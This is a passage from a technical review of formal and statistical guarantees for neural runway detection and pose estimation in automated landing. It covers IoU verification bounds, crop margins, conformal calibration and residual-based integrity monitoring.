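*Perception with Guarantees*, which Shoukry co-wrote, needs no trained estimator and so avoids these constants. The method divides the pose region into boxes and computes in advance which pixels the target could cover from each box. Given an image, the method discards every box from which the target could not cover all the switched-on pixels. In the remaining boxes, the pixels near each corner of the target give linear limits on the pose.

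In the simulated landing, with the painted number "30" as the target, this left an average of 42 out of 5,979 boxes. The linear limits then reduced the set of possible poses to 0.16% of the region's volume, in just under 3 seconds per image. Because the pose has six dimensions, the volume figure makes the bounds on each pose number look tighter than they are. If the set shrank equally in all six, each number would still span about a third of its original range, since 0.34⁶ is about 0.0016.

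### Poses or perturbations

The keypoint proofs and the Irvine work make statements of different kinds. For a photograph x₀ taken at pose ξ₀, a robustness proof shows that

for all x in X(x₀), ‖p̂(x) − ξ₀‖ ≤ ε.

A control analysis can't use this directly, because it follows the aircraft from one position to the next and needs a bound on the pose estimate at each of them. Proofs for 1,000 photographs cover only 1,000 positions, so even a verified rate of 100% would not cover the positions in between. Covering those would require input sets that extend from each photograph to its neighbours. A grid with only ten values for each of the six pose parameters would already need a million photographs, and the camera-motion proofs of Durand and colleagues mostly failed even for very small movements.

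A guarantee for every pose in Ξ has the form the analysis needs. It is the conformance half of a perception contract in which M(ξ) contains all estimates within ε of ξ, and unlike the learned contract for the auto-landing study, it allows no exceptions. In the one-line steering model, an aircraft that starts within ε of the centreline then stays within ε, as long as its pose remains in Ξ. The autopilot can instead use the pose set from *Perception with Guarantees* in flight. The paper on geometric generative models likewise suggests intersecting its certified set with a prediction from the aircraft's motion.

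On the other hand, a robustness proof starts from a real photograph, with real grass, worn paint and shadows. A guarantee over poses covers drawings. The noise term joins the two kinds of statement:

for all ξ in Ξ and every image x that differs from C(ξ) in at most n pixels, ‖p̂(x) − ξ‖ ≤ ε + L_E·√n.

A control analysis can use this version for a real aircraft if every real image taken at a pose ξ in Ξ lies within n pixels of the drawing C(ξ).

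### How well real images match the drawing

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* compared drawings of the traffic sign with event-camera images and found the corners up to about 3 pixels apart at a resolution of 640 × 480. A 3-pixel shift along a single edge 100 pixels long flips 300 pixels. With the runway estimator's L_E of 0.4, that adds about 7 mm to the position bound, which is negligible, and about 7° to the rotation bound, which is not.

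Clutter is harder to deal with. The 2023 guarantee requires that nothing else in the image looks like a runway, and that no other object touches the pixels that the runway could cover from the correct cell. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that a lookalike becomes less likely as the target's shape becomes more intricate. This is reasonable for buildings and roads, but a parallel runway has almost the same markings. The 2026 work relaxes the requirement by allowing up to n pixels of clutter inside the mask. As a result, the system may report several candidate poses, and the guarantee is only that one of them is close to the truth, so something else has to choose between them.

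*Perception with Guarantees* relies on the event camera and the noise budget to handle changes in light. The budget is more realistic than it may seem, because the wrong pixels can be anywhere, including all in one place. However, the paper acknowledges that a large object in front of the target or a global change in illumination would exceed it. The budget of 3,072 pixels is also an empirical choice, so other conditions might exceed it too. The method assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges. It also assumes that the target is clearly visible, which excludes much bad weather. On 138 real images of a traffic sign, the pose set always contained the true pose, and it took up 1.17% of the region's volume with basic noise removal and 5.54% without.

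All four studies use an ideal pinhole camera without lens distortion. An operator could correct the distortion before processing the image and treat the remaining error as noise. *Perception with Guarantees* can also allow the focal length and the target's dimensions to vary within limits, but this makes the pose set larger. That would cover errors like the wrong runway width in Florida. In the 2022 study, Santa Cruz and Shoukry list two limitations among others: their method does not model image noise, and it needs more computation as the number of pixels grows. Li and colleagues say that study provides strong guarantees, but object that building the camera model requires expertise and that the method serves only one application and leaves out variations in the environment.

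A system can partly check the match in flight. The 2026 pipeline draws the target for a grid of poses around its estimate and compares each drawing with the camera image. If none fits, it reports that the target is absent, which gives a landing system a principled reason to withhold its output. The check is less reliable with noisy images, because an image without the target may lie within n pixels of some drawing.

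None of the four studies tested its method on images of a full-size runway. A first test could use the hand-labelled frames from real landings in LARD. A researcher could draw the runway from the labelled corners, reduce each frame to black and white, and count the pixels that differ between the two.

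## What should be guaranteed about the runway bounding box?

A detector box that is too small or too far to one side can leave a runway corner outside the crop. If the box is much too large, the runway fills so few of the crop's pixels that the second network can't locate the corners precisely. A useful guarantee has to exclude both errors. Most existing proofs guarantee a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so the designer needs to know how large each error can still be at a given overlap.

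### Overlap as a requirement

Let the predicted box extend from x₁ to x₂ horizontally and from y₁ to y₂ vertically, and let a star mark the edges of the true box. The area that the two boxes share is

I = (min(x₂, x₂*) − max(x₁, x₁*)) · (min(y₂, y₂*) − max(y₁, y₁*)),

or zero if either factor is negative. If A and A* are the areas of the two boxes, their intersection over union is

IoU = I / (A + A* − I).

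Subtracting I in the denominator prevents the shared area from counting twice.

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA define a stability property that requires the predicted box's IoU with the true box to stay at or above a threshold t for every image in X. The predicted box is the one with the highest objectness, the detector's estimate of the probability that a box contains an object. The team describes the property as a minimal requirement for trusting the system. In the proof, an ordinary verifier first computes an interval for each of the box's four edges, then a separate program works out how low the IoU can fall within those intervals. The second step needs its own method because the IoU involves products and a quotient, while standard verifiers handle linear conditions.

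### Loose and exact bounds on the overlap

The simplest method replaces every number in the formula with an interval and bounds each operation separately. Suppose the true box is 10 × 7 pixels and each predicted edge may be off by one pixel in either direction. The shared area can be as small as 8 × 5 = 40, and the predicted box can be as large as 12 × 9 = 108. The method combines the two and returns

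40 / (70 + 108 − 40) = 0.29.

No single box produces this value, because a predicted box with an area of 108 completely covers the true box and so shares all 70 of its pixels. The method ignores how the predicted box's area and its overlap with the true box are related, just as interval propagation ignores the relation between two units that depend on the same pixel.

(The formula in the 2024 paper has a plus where the union needs a minus. With a plus, even a perfect box would score only 1/3, and the loose method could never prove an IoU of 0.5. It did prove some, so the plus is presumably a misprint that didn't affect the software.)

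The exact minimum is easy to find once it is clear how the IoU changes when one edge moves. Take the right edge of the predicted box, and suppose it lies to the left of the true right edge. Let h be the height of the predicted box, and let the shared area be c wide and s high, so that I = c·s. If the edge moves right by a small distance d, the shared area grows by s·d and the union U grows by (h − s)·d. The IoU therefore rises if

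s·U > c·s·(h − s), or U > c·(h − s).

This always holds, because the union contains the whole predicted box, whose area is at least c·h. Moving the edge further beyond the true edge enlarges the union but not the intersection, so the IoU falls. The same is true of the other three edges.

The IoU thus rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls as the edge moves away. Over any edge's interval, the IoU is lowest at one of the two ends, wherever the other edges are. The minimum over all four intervals is therefore at one of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations of end points. The program computes the IoU for each combination and takes the smallest. For the maximum, it moves each edge as close to its true position as the interval allows.

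The table applies both methods to a small box and a large one. In every row, the worst box has all four edges moved inwards.

| True box | Possible error of each edge | Exact minimum IoU | Loose bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 28 × 25 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 10 × 7 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 28 × 25 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.72 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the exact method accepts three of the four cases and the loose method only one. The scores in the table also depend strongly on box size. A one-pixel error barely lowers the large box's score but brings the small box's score close to the threshold.

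The bounds are exact only for the given intervals. If the detector always moves its edges together, the 10 × 7 box may shift one pixel to the right without shrinking, which gives an IoU of 0.82. The intervals don't show that the edges move together, so the second step still returns 0.57.

The Airbus and ONERA team published a later version, VerifIoU, in 2025. According to a summary by Rossetti (2026), also titled *VerifIoU*, it finds the minimum and maximum by the same two rules. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) correct some misprints in the team's derivatives and find the same pattern of rises and falls.

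### The test on runway images

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, between 0.33 and 1.08 NM from the runway. The images are 256 × 256 pixels, and the true boxes have areas of 70 to 706 pixels, about the range of the two boxes in the table above. With a threshold of 0.5 and CROWN's linear bounds on the edges, the two methods proved the following shares of boxes stable:

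| Perturbation | Exact IoU bounds | Loose IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| Noise 0.0006 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| Noise 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brightness 0.004 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Brightness 0.006 | 86.1% | 38.9% |
| Brightness 0.008 | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Contrast 0.01 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Contrast 0.02 | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| Contrast 0.03 | 38.1% | 13.4% |

The denominators are unclear. The percentages for noise and brightness all fit a total of 36 boxes, and those for contrast fit 97, but neither total matches the 40 images the paper describes. If the total for noise was 36 boxes, then 97.2% is 35 of them.

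Both columns use the same network and the same edge intervals, so the entire difference comes from the arithmetic of the second step. That step takes almost no time compared with the first, but the exact method helps only if the edge intervals are fairly narrow. At a noise level of 0.0004, it proved only 8.3% of boxes stable with the hybrid of CROWN and interval propagation, and none with pure interval propagation.

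The perturbations are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level, and a brightness change of 0.008 is two grey levels.

Proofs also become harder with distance. For images along one approach, the team computed the worst-case IoU under a brightness change of 0.002 and found that it fell as low as 0.34. They conclude that their network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away, and suggest adding a safety net at run time or training the network to keep its bounds tight. Part of the drop may come from the small size of a distant runway's box rather than from the network, because the size example shows that the same edge error in pixels lowers IoU much more when the box is small.

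### Combining the box with the keypoints

To estimate what the whole pipeline can withstand, Cohen and colleagues put their results beside the zero-tolerance keypoint proofs for Boeing's prototype and take the smaller permitted perturbation in each row:

| Perturbation | Images proved | Box stage | Keypoint stage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
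| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

They call this combination naive, and it can't serve as a guarantee for the pipeline. The shares don't combine as the table implies. If each stage passes on 80% of images, both may pass on as few as 60%. The two stages also come from different projects with different networks and images.

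A more basic problem is that the Boeing network processes the whole camera image, shrunk to a fixed size. In a two-network system, a perturbation that moves the box also moves and rescales the crop. The second network's input then changes in brightness and also shifts by several pixels, which the keypoint proofs don't cover. For a combined guarantee to be sound, the second network's input set would have to include every crop that the first stage permits.

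The team leaves open at what distance the detector should be stable and with what threshold. The purpose of the box suggests an answer to both questions.

### What the crop has to contain

A crop that contains the true box contains all four corners, but an IoU threshold doesn't ensure this. Suppose the predicted box is ŵ pixels wide and the true box extends e pixels beyond its right side, while the other three edges are perfect. Then

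IoU = ŵ / (ŵ + e),

and a threshold of t permits

e ≤ ŵ·(1 − t)/t.

No other arrangement allows a larger e. If the true box is h* high, the union contains the shared area, which is at most ŵ·h*, and a separate strip of area e·h*. The IoU therefore can't exceed ŵ/(ŵ + e).

At t = 0.5, the runway may extend beyond one side by the full width of the predicted box. For an aircraft on the centreline, the box could contain only the left half of the runway, miss both right-hand corners and still meet the requirement.

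Landing systems therefore enlarge the box before they crop. If the margin on each side is m times the predicted width, the crop is sure to contain the runway's full width when m ≥ (1 − t)/t, which is the same as

t ≥ 1/(1 + m).

The same formula applies to the height. Ferreira and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 on each side, so the threshold has to be at least 0.83. Daedalean's software enlarges the box to three times its size, so m is 1 if the box stays in the middle, and a threshold of 0.5 is enough. The customary value of 0.5 is therefore adequate for Daedalean's published design but much too low for the one published by Ferreira and colleagues.

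An IoU threshold t also limits how oversized the box can be. The IoU is at most the true width w* divided by the predicted width ŵ, so ŵ is at most w*/t. At t = 0.5, the box may be twice as wide as the runway. In Daedalean's crop of 128 pixels, the runway would then be about 21 pixels wide instead of 43.

The IoU is still a roundabout way to state what the crop needs. A predicted box centred on the runway but 1.5 times too wide and 1.5 times too high has an IoU of 0.44 and fails at 0.5. Yet Daedalean's crop would contain the whole runway at a width of 28 pixels, which may be perfectly usable. It is more direct to require

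x₁ − m·(x₂ − x₁) ≤ x₁*,

x₂ + m·(x₂ − x₁) ≥ x₂*,

x₂ − x₁ ≤ c·w*,

and the same for the vertical edges. The first two conditions keep the runway inside the crop, and the third limits the size of the box to c times the true width. All of them are linear in the network's four outputs. For a detector that outputs its edges directly, an ordinary verifier can check them without computing an IoU, and it can keep track of edges that move together.

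The value of c follows from the corner tolerance. With a 45 m runway, a pixel of Daedalean's crop covers about 1.05 m if the box has the right width, and 1.05·(ŵ/w*) m in general. Suppose the landing tolerates a sideways error of 4 m, the attitude is known, and the second network's corners can all shift together by up to two crop pixels. Then

2 · 1.05 · (ŵ/w*) ≤ 4,

so the box can be at most 1.9 times too wide. A more accurate keypoint network would allow a larger box.

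The same reasoning gives a distance. If each edge can be wrong by δ pixels, the worst predicted box is 2δ narrower than the true one, and the runway extends δ pixels beyond each side. The margin covers this if δ ≤ m·(w* − 2δ), or

w* ≥ (2 + 1/m)·δ.

The true box must therefore be at least 7δ wide with a margin of 0.2, and 3δ with a margin of 1. For a 256-pixel image with a 60° field of view and a 45 m runway, an edge error of one pixel is acceptable up to about 1,400 m with the smaller margin and 3,300 m with the larger one. Beyond these distances, the detector needs a sharper image or smaller edge errors. The main benefit of a larger margin is the longer range, but it also makes the crop coarser.

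When the camera moves, the true box has to move too. Rossetti points out that a rotated runway no longer fits an upright rectangle well, and suggests measuring the overlap with a polygon that follows the runway's outline. For cropping, the upright box is still the right reference because the crop is also upright. The box's edges are the smallest and largest coordinates of the runway's four moved corners, so the specification's writer can compute them from the camera's new pose.

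### Setting the margin from data

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* starts from the same concern about lost corners. The study measures coverage by the intersection over area,

IoA = I / A*,

the share of the true box that the predicted box covers. Enlarging a box never lowers its IoA, whereas its IoU falls once the extra area lies outside the runway.

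The study chooses the margin by conformal prediction, which needs a trained detector and a set of labelled images that played no part in training. The procedure for the left edge is as follows:

1. Run the detector on n calibration images. For each one, record r = x₁ − x₁*, the distance by which the edge would have to move outwards to reach the true edge. If the box already extends too far, r is negative.
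2. Sort the n values and take the one at position (1 − α/4)·(n + 1), rounded up. Here α is the permitted share of boxes that fail to cover the runway.
3. In use, move the left edge of every predicted box outwards by this amount.

The other three edges get their own margins in the same way. With α = 0.3 and 199 calibration images, each margin is the 185th smallest value. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 185th calibration value is at most 15 in 200, or 7.5%. Across four edges, the chance that any of them falls short is at most 30%, so the enlarged box contains the true one with a probability of at least 70%. This calculation can be done without any knowledge of the network.

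The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's size. For a fractional margin, the procedure divides each horizontal error by the predicted width and each vertical error by the predicted height before sorting.

The study applied both versions to two small detectors from the YOLO family, fine-tuned on LARD, with α = 0.3. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, ranks boxes by confidence and averages the share that are correct over different levels of recall (the share of runways found). A box counts as correct if its IoU is high enough. The study's own measure, C-mAP, also requires an IoA of 1.

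| Detector | Margin | Boxes that cover the runway | Average margin per side | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | – | 0 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6 | None | – | 0 | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7 | 52.7 |

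Detectors that score almost perfectly on the usual measure rarely enclose the whole runway, because a well-trained detector places each edge slightly inside the true edge about as often as slightly outside. If the errors on the four edges were independent, only about one box in 16 would enclose the runway completely.

The C-mAP values exaggerate the problem, because a detector that covers the runway in a share p of images scores only roughly p² if each image gives one box and confidence is unrelated to coverage. The reported figures fit this well. A share of 0.771 predicts a score of about 59, and the reported score is 56.9. By the same estimate, about 9% of YOLOv5's original boxes and 11% of YOLOv6's cover the runway.

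Most of the boxes that fall short probably miss only a thin strip. When the study averages over minimum IoA values from 0.8 to 1, the detectors without a margin score 47 and 52. The margins that bring coverage above 70% increase the box's width and height by only 11 to 16% on average, or 6 to 8% per side. A crop margin of 20% per side would probably cover considerably more than 77% of these runways.

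The fixed margin of 9 pixels on every side enlarges a distant runway's 20 × 20 box to 38 × 38, which lowers its IoU to 0.28 even if the original box was perfect. This probably explains why mAP falls further with the fixed margin than with the proportional one. Some enlarged boxes in the study do fall below an IoU of 0.5. Near the runway, where a detector's errors in pixels are likely to be larger, 9 pixels may be too few. The guarantee permits this because it applies to the average over all images, so good results at long range can compensate for poor ones at short range. Calibrating separately for several ranges of distance would fix this, but would require more labelled images.

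A failure rate of three in ten is far too high for a landing, and lowering it takes more calibration images. The position in step 2 must not exceed n, so α = 0.01 requires at least 399 images and α = 10⁻⁶ requires about four million.

A verifier could also use the calibrated margins as m, a realistic choice because they reflect the detector's errors on ordinary images. The proof would then have to show that small perturbations don't push the edges beyond these margins. The conformal guarantee alone covers such perturbations only if the calibration images contain them in the right proportion.

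### Missed runways and competing boxes

In the conformal study, coverage is the share of predicted boxes that enclose their runway. If the detector reports no box, there is no box to enlarge, and the miss doesn't lower coverage. So the specification again needs a second requirement, that the detector reports a box.

Whether a box is kept depends on the confidence scores. A YOLO detector proposes many boxes for each image, each with its own score. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes non-maximum suppression, the usual procedure for reducing their number. The procedure discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, keeps the most confident of the rest, and deletes all boxes that overlap it too much. It repeats the last two steps until every box has been kept or deleted. The detector can miss a runway if a slight change in the image lowers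 the scores of all the boxes around it below the threshold.

The YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) tests for such a loss. Its network, a much reduced YOLOv2, proposes 845 boxes for a 52 × 52 pixel image. A verifier must prove that under every permitted perturbation, at least one box still detects the object with sufficient confidence.

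This is necessary for a landing system but not sufficient, because the system may use a different box from the one that passes. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), one way detectors miss objects is that a badly placed box with a higher score suppresses a well-placed one. The landing software would then crop around the wrong box even though a good one was available.

A proof has to cover every box that could score highest. As with the pixels of a heatmap, the verifier can rule out a box if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another. All the remaining boxes have to meet the position requirement. Brückner and colleagues use this rule to verify complete detectors. Their program classifies an image as robust if every box that could score highest overlaps the true box well enough and has the right class, and if the highest score is sure to exceed the confidence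 threshold, which rules out a missed runway.

Their detectors are also closer to those used in practice than the small network of Cohen and colleagues. These detectors start from fixed rectangles, called anchors, and predict how far to shift and stretch each one. The network therefore determines a box's centre and width, and converting these to intervals for the edges loses information. Suppose the centre lies between 49 and 51 and the width between 18 and 22. The left edge is then between 38 and 42 and the right edge between 58 and 62. Taken separately, these intervals allow a box from 42 to 58, which is only 16 wide. If the true box extends from 40 to 60 and the heights agree, the edge intervals give a minimum IoU of 0.8, but the actual minimum is 0.9.

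Brückner and colleagues avoid this by keeping the limits on the centre and the width when they search for the minimum IoU. The minimum no longer has to be at a corner of the region, but they prove that checking 169 combinations of edge positions is enough. The crop conditions would not need a search. The left side of the crop is at the centre minus (½ + m) times the width, so the worst case combines the largest centre with the smallest width.

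They tested one SSD detector and two YOLOv3-tiny detectors on LARD, each with 50 images that the network handled correctly before any change. SSD and YOLOv3 are well-known designs, and these versions have between 8.7 and 11.3 million parameters. The table gives the number of images proved robust:

| Detector and image size | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
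| SSD, 128 × 128 | 40 | 9 | 42 | 30 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | 50 | 42 | 50 | 43 |

The program found a counterexample for each of the remaining images in the table, so none was left undecided. In one example, the IoU fell from 0.89 to 0.11 although the runway was still clearly visible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, more than ten times the largest change in the LARD results above. Proofs for realistic changes in overall brightness thus seem feasible for detectors of moderate size. The team also proved robustness to some motion blur, but didn't report results for independent pixel noise.

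Because the program splits undecided cases, the tightness of the IoU bound matters less. Brückner and colleagues report that their bounds are more than 50% tighter than the earlier ones, but the program took about as long with either. For SSD at a brightness change of 0.05, it took 390 seconds per image with the earlier bounds and 405 with the new ones. The new bounds save some splitting, but each takes longer to compute. The large gap between exact and loose bounds in the Reykjavík test came from a single-pass method that doesn't split cases.

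The network's design made a much bigger difference. YOLOv3 normally shrinks its intermediate images by taking the maximum of neighbouring values, which is nonlinear. The team used the average instead. This lowered the smaller detector's mAP only from 86.9% to 86.6%, but cut the time per image for a brightness change of 0.1 from 970 to 20 seconds. With the original design, 9 of the 50 images remained undecided at the half-hour limit.

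Distant runways are still a weak point. For the 64 × 64 detector, the team cropped the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. This minimum excludes the smallest runways, whose boxes lose the most IoU per pixel of error. The cropping also assumes that the runway has already been roughly located, which is the detector's own task in a landing system.

The proofs cover images with one runway, and Brückner and colleagues leave interactions between several objects in non-maximum suppression for later work. Liu and colleagues include non-maximum suppression in their probabilistic method for YOLO, which aims to show that objects don't disappear under small perturbations. Brückner and colleagues object that probabilistic certificates are unsound even for small models. This objection rules out the method for a requirement that allows no exceptions.

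At an airport with parallel runways, two well-placed boxes may have almost equal scores, and a small change in light can decide which comes first. If the specification names one runway as the true one, the proof fails at any useful overlap threshold, because the other runway's box could score higher and its IoU with the intended runway is close to zero. Nothing in the image shows which runway the aircraft is cleared for, so the detector isn't at fault. A more sensible specification would require each visible runway to have a box that covers it, and let separate software choose between the runways using the planned approach and a rough position from other sensors. The system needed to make this choice on two approaches in the Florida flights, where a parallel runway came into view first.

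## What can be guaranteed with a stated probability or checked in flight?

A proof covers only images that a formula can describe, so it leaves out haze, worn paint and unfamiliar airports. For these, a designer can use real examples to calibrate an error bound that holds with a stated probability, or have the aircraft check each estimate in flight.

### From calibrated corners to a set of poses

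*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, by Heng Yang and Marco Pavone, applies conformal prediction, the calibration procedure behind the box margins above, to keypoints and carries the result through to the pose. For each keypoint k, the program reads the most likely pixel qₖ and its probability pₖ from a heatmap. If yₖ is the true position, the image's score is

s = maxₖ pₖ·‖yₖ − qₖ‖.

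A high score means the network was confident about a keypoint but misplaced it. The program computes the score for n labelled calibration images and takes the score at position (1 − α)·(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold s*. In use, each keypoint gets a disk of radius s*/pₖ around qₖ. With s* = 0.6 pixels, a keypoint with peak probability 0.3 gets a radius of 2 pixels, and one with 0.1 gets 6 pixels.

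Because the score takes the maximum over all keypoints, the disks contain all the true keypoints together with a probability of at least 1 − α. Calibrating each keypoint separately gives a much weaker result. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025) calibrated square regions this way on photographs of tabletop objects. The squares contained 90.7% of the keypoints, but all the keypoints of an object only 68.5% of the time. If each of four runway corners has a 90% guarantee, the guarantee for all four together is only 60%.

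The pose uncertainty set contains every pose whose projected keypoints all fall inside their disks. The true pose projects onto the true keypoints, so it is in the set exactly when those keypoints are all in their disks. The set therefore contains the true pose with the same probability, 1 − α. This step uses the exact projection equations and doesn't depend on a PnP solver.

The 45 m runway from the earlier example is now 3,000 m away from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and known attitude. If both near corners have disks with a radius of 1 pixel, the threshold is between 28 and 32 pixels wide in the image, so the distance is between about 2,810 and 3,210 m. The sideways position can vary by only 1.5 m in either direction, so the pose set is about 400 m long and 3 m wide.

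An autopilot usually needs a single pose estimate. To get one, Yang and Pavone sample points from three disks at a time, compute the matching poses, keep those that lie in the set and average them. The worst-case error is the largest distance from this average to any pose in the set. Finding it exactly is hard because the set has an irregular shape, so they solve an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large, which gives a valid but possibly loose upper bound.

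### Coverage and the size of the bounds

Yang and Pavone calibrated on 200 images of eight household objects and tested on 1,214, including those 200. The share of images whose pose set contained the true pose was generally within 5 percentage points of the targets of 90% and 60%. Including the calibration images in the test probably made the result look slightly better than it would have on new images alone.

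Coverage also varies with the choice of calibration images. For a system calibrated on 200 images for 90% coverage, the distribution of true coverage across calibration sets has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky set could leave coverage at 86%.

The bounds are reasonably tight for most test images, but some rotation bounds reach 180°, which excludes no rotation. The study's supplement attributes this mainly to an egg box that annotators had apparently labelled inconsistently. The egg box's disks had to be about ten times as large as those of the other objects to contain the wrong labels.

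Computing time was another obstacle. A quick version of the calculation took 0.1 seconds but never gave a rotation bound below 100° at the 90% level. The tighter version was practically exact in 99% of 8,784 rotation problems but took about 8 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 30 m/s travels 240 m.

*CLOSURE* (2024) cut the average time to under 0.3 seconds on a graphics processor. But it approximates the smallest enclosing ball from the inside, so its result may be too small and isn't itself a guaranteed bound.

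Shaikewitz and colleagues keep the guarantee but replace the ball with an ellipsoid, which suits a runway much better. A ball around the sliver in the example needs a radius of at least 200 m, even though the sideways position is known to 1.5 m. On the tabletop images, their position bounds had volumes several orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. The quick version of their method took 39 milliseconds and the tighter version took 548, compared with 238 milliseconds and 3.7 seconds for their own implementation of Yang and Pavone's method. For rotation, only the quick version was clearly better.

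### When the coverage guarantee lapses

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new image and the calibration images must be like draws from the same pool, in an order that doesn't matter. Yang and Pavone warn that consecutive frames from a single video usually violate this. Images taken in new weather also violate it, as does an image an attacker chooses because the network fails on it. Coverage of 99% over ordinary images therefore does not guarantee anything for the attacker's image.

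Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured the damage. They calibrated Yang and Pavone's method on synthetic images of a satellite and tested it on real photographs of a model satellite, under diffuse light and under a direct lamp. They then repeated the calibration after an image-translation network had given the synthetic images the look of the real ones. The target was 90%:

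| Test images | Calibration images | True pose in the set | Empty set | Wrong set without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse light | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Diffuse light | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Direct lamp | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Direct lamp | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

An empty set means that no pose fits all the disks, so the system can detect that something is wrong. In the last column, the set looks normal but excludes the true pose. With synthetic calibration and a 70% target, coverage fell to 10.4% under diffuse light and 1.5% under the lamp.

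Translation restored the coverage but made the disks much larger. In two example images at the 90% level, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The translation networks were also trained on the real test images, though without their labels. Chenni and colleagues call this a favourable setting and claim no formal guarantee for other conditions.

A landing system calibrated on LARD would face the same risk, because nearly all of LARD's labelled images are synthetic. Even with suitable images, the guarantee holds only on average, so the failures may all occur under the same conditions.

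### Corners with predicted uncertainty

A runtime check looks for errors in the current image instead of relying on an average. Satellite receivers on aircraft have long used such a check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether the measured distances are all consistent with one position. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes RAIM as detecting satellite failures and computing the largest position errors that the detector is not expected to catch.

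Valentin and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Airbus, adapted the detector to runway corners. The test needs to know how large an ordinary error is, so their network predicts a standard deviation σ for each coordinate along with the coordinate itself. During training, an error of e pixels costs

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

This cost is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network gains nothing by being overconfident or vague. (The formula as printed counts the second term twice, which would favour a σ about 30% too small.)

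The team tested three versions on 1,261 LARD images, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. The mean corner errors were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The test conditions were favorable, though. The software used the true corners to choose crops that contained the whole runway, and the team split the images into training and validation sets at random, so both sets probably show many of the same runways.

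For the smallest network, the predicted σ was typically about 1 pixel and matched the actual errors well. It was slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing it by about 20% for safety-critical use.

### The residual test step by step

The software computes the pose from the corners by PnP, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates. It then projects the known runway corners back into the image from that pose and adds up the squared differences:

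T = Σ ((predicted − reprojected)/σ)².

Because PnP fits six pose numbers to eight coordinates, errors can show up in T in only two independent ways. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the predicted σ, T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

Pr(T > t) = e^(−t/2).

In their follow-up study, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues allow one false alarm in 100,000 images, which gives a threshold of t = 23. The system rejects an image if T is larger. (The 2025 algorithm as printed has the comparison the wrong way round, but the accompanying text describes this test.)

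The exponential makes the false-alarm rate very sensitive to σ. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, T grows by a factor of 1.44, and the rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

Suppose the runway in the example is also 3,000 m long, the camera is 150 m above it, the attitude is unknown and every σ is 1 pixel. The near end is then 30 pixels wide and the far end 15. Changes in height and pitch can absorb any vertical shift of either end, and changes in sideways position and yaw can absorb any horizontal shift. Only two things are left to check: whether the tilts of the two ends agree on one roll angle, and whether their widths w₁ and w₂ agree on one distance Z. The widths contribute

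min over Z of [(w₁ − 90,000/Z)² + (w₂ − 90,000/(Z + 3,000))²] / 2.

The division by 2 is needed because each width is the difference between two uncertain coordinates.

If the network puts one far corner 10 pixels too far out, w₂ is 25. The best-fitting distance is about 2,800 m, but it still fits badly. T is 47, so the system rejects the image.

If the same error affects a near corner, w₁ is 40. A distance of 2,270 m then gives widths of 39.6 and 17.1 pixels, which is close to the prediction. T is 2.2, a value that noise alone exceeds in a third of images, so the system accepts a pose that is 730 m too close and 50 m too low.

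| Error in the corners | T | Result | Error in the accepted pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One far corner 10 pixels too far out | 47 | Rejected | – |
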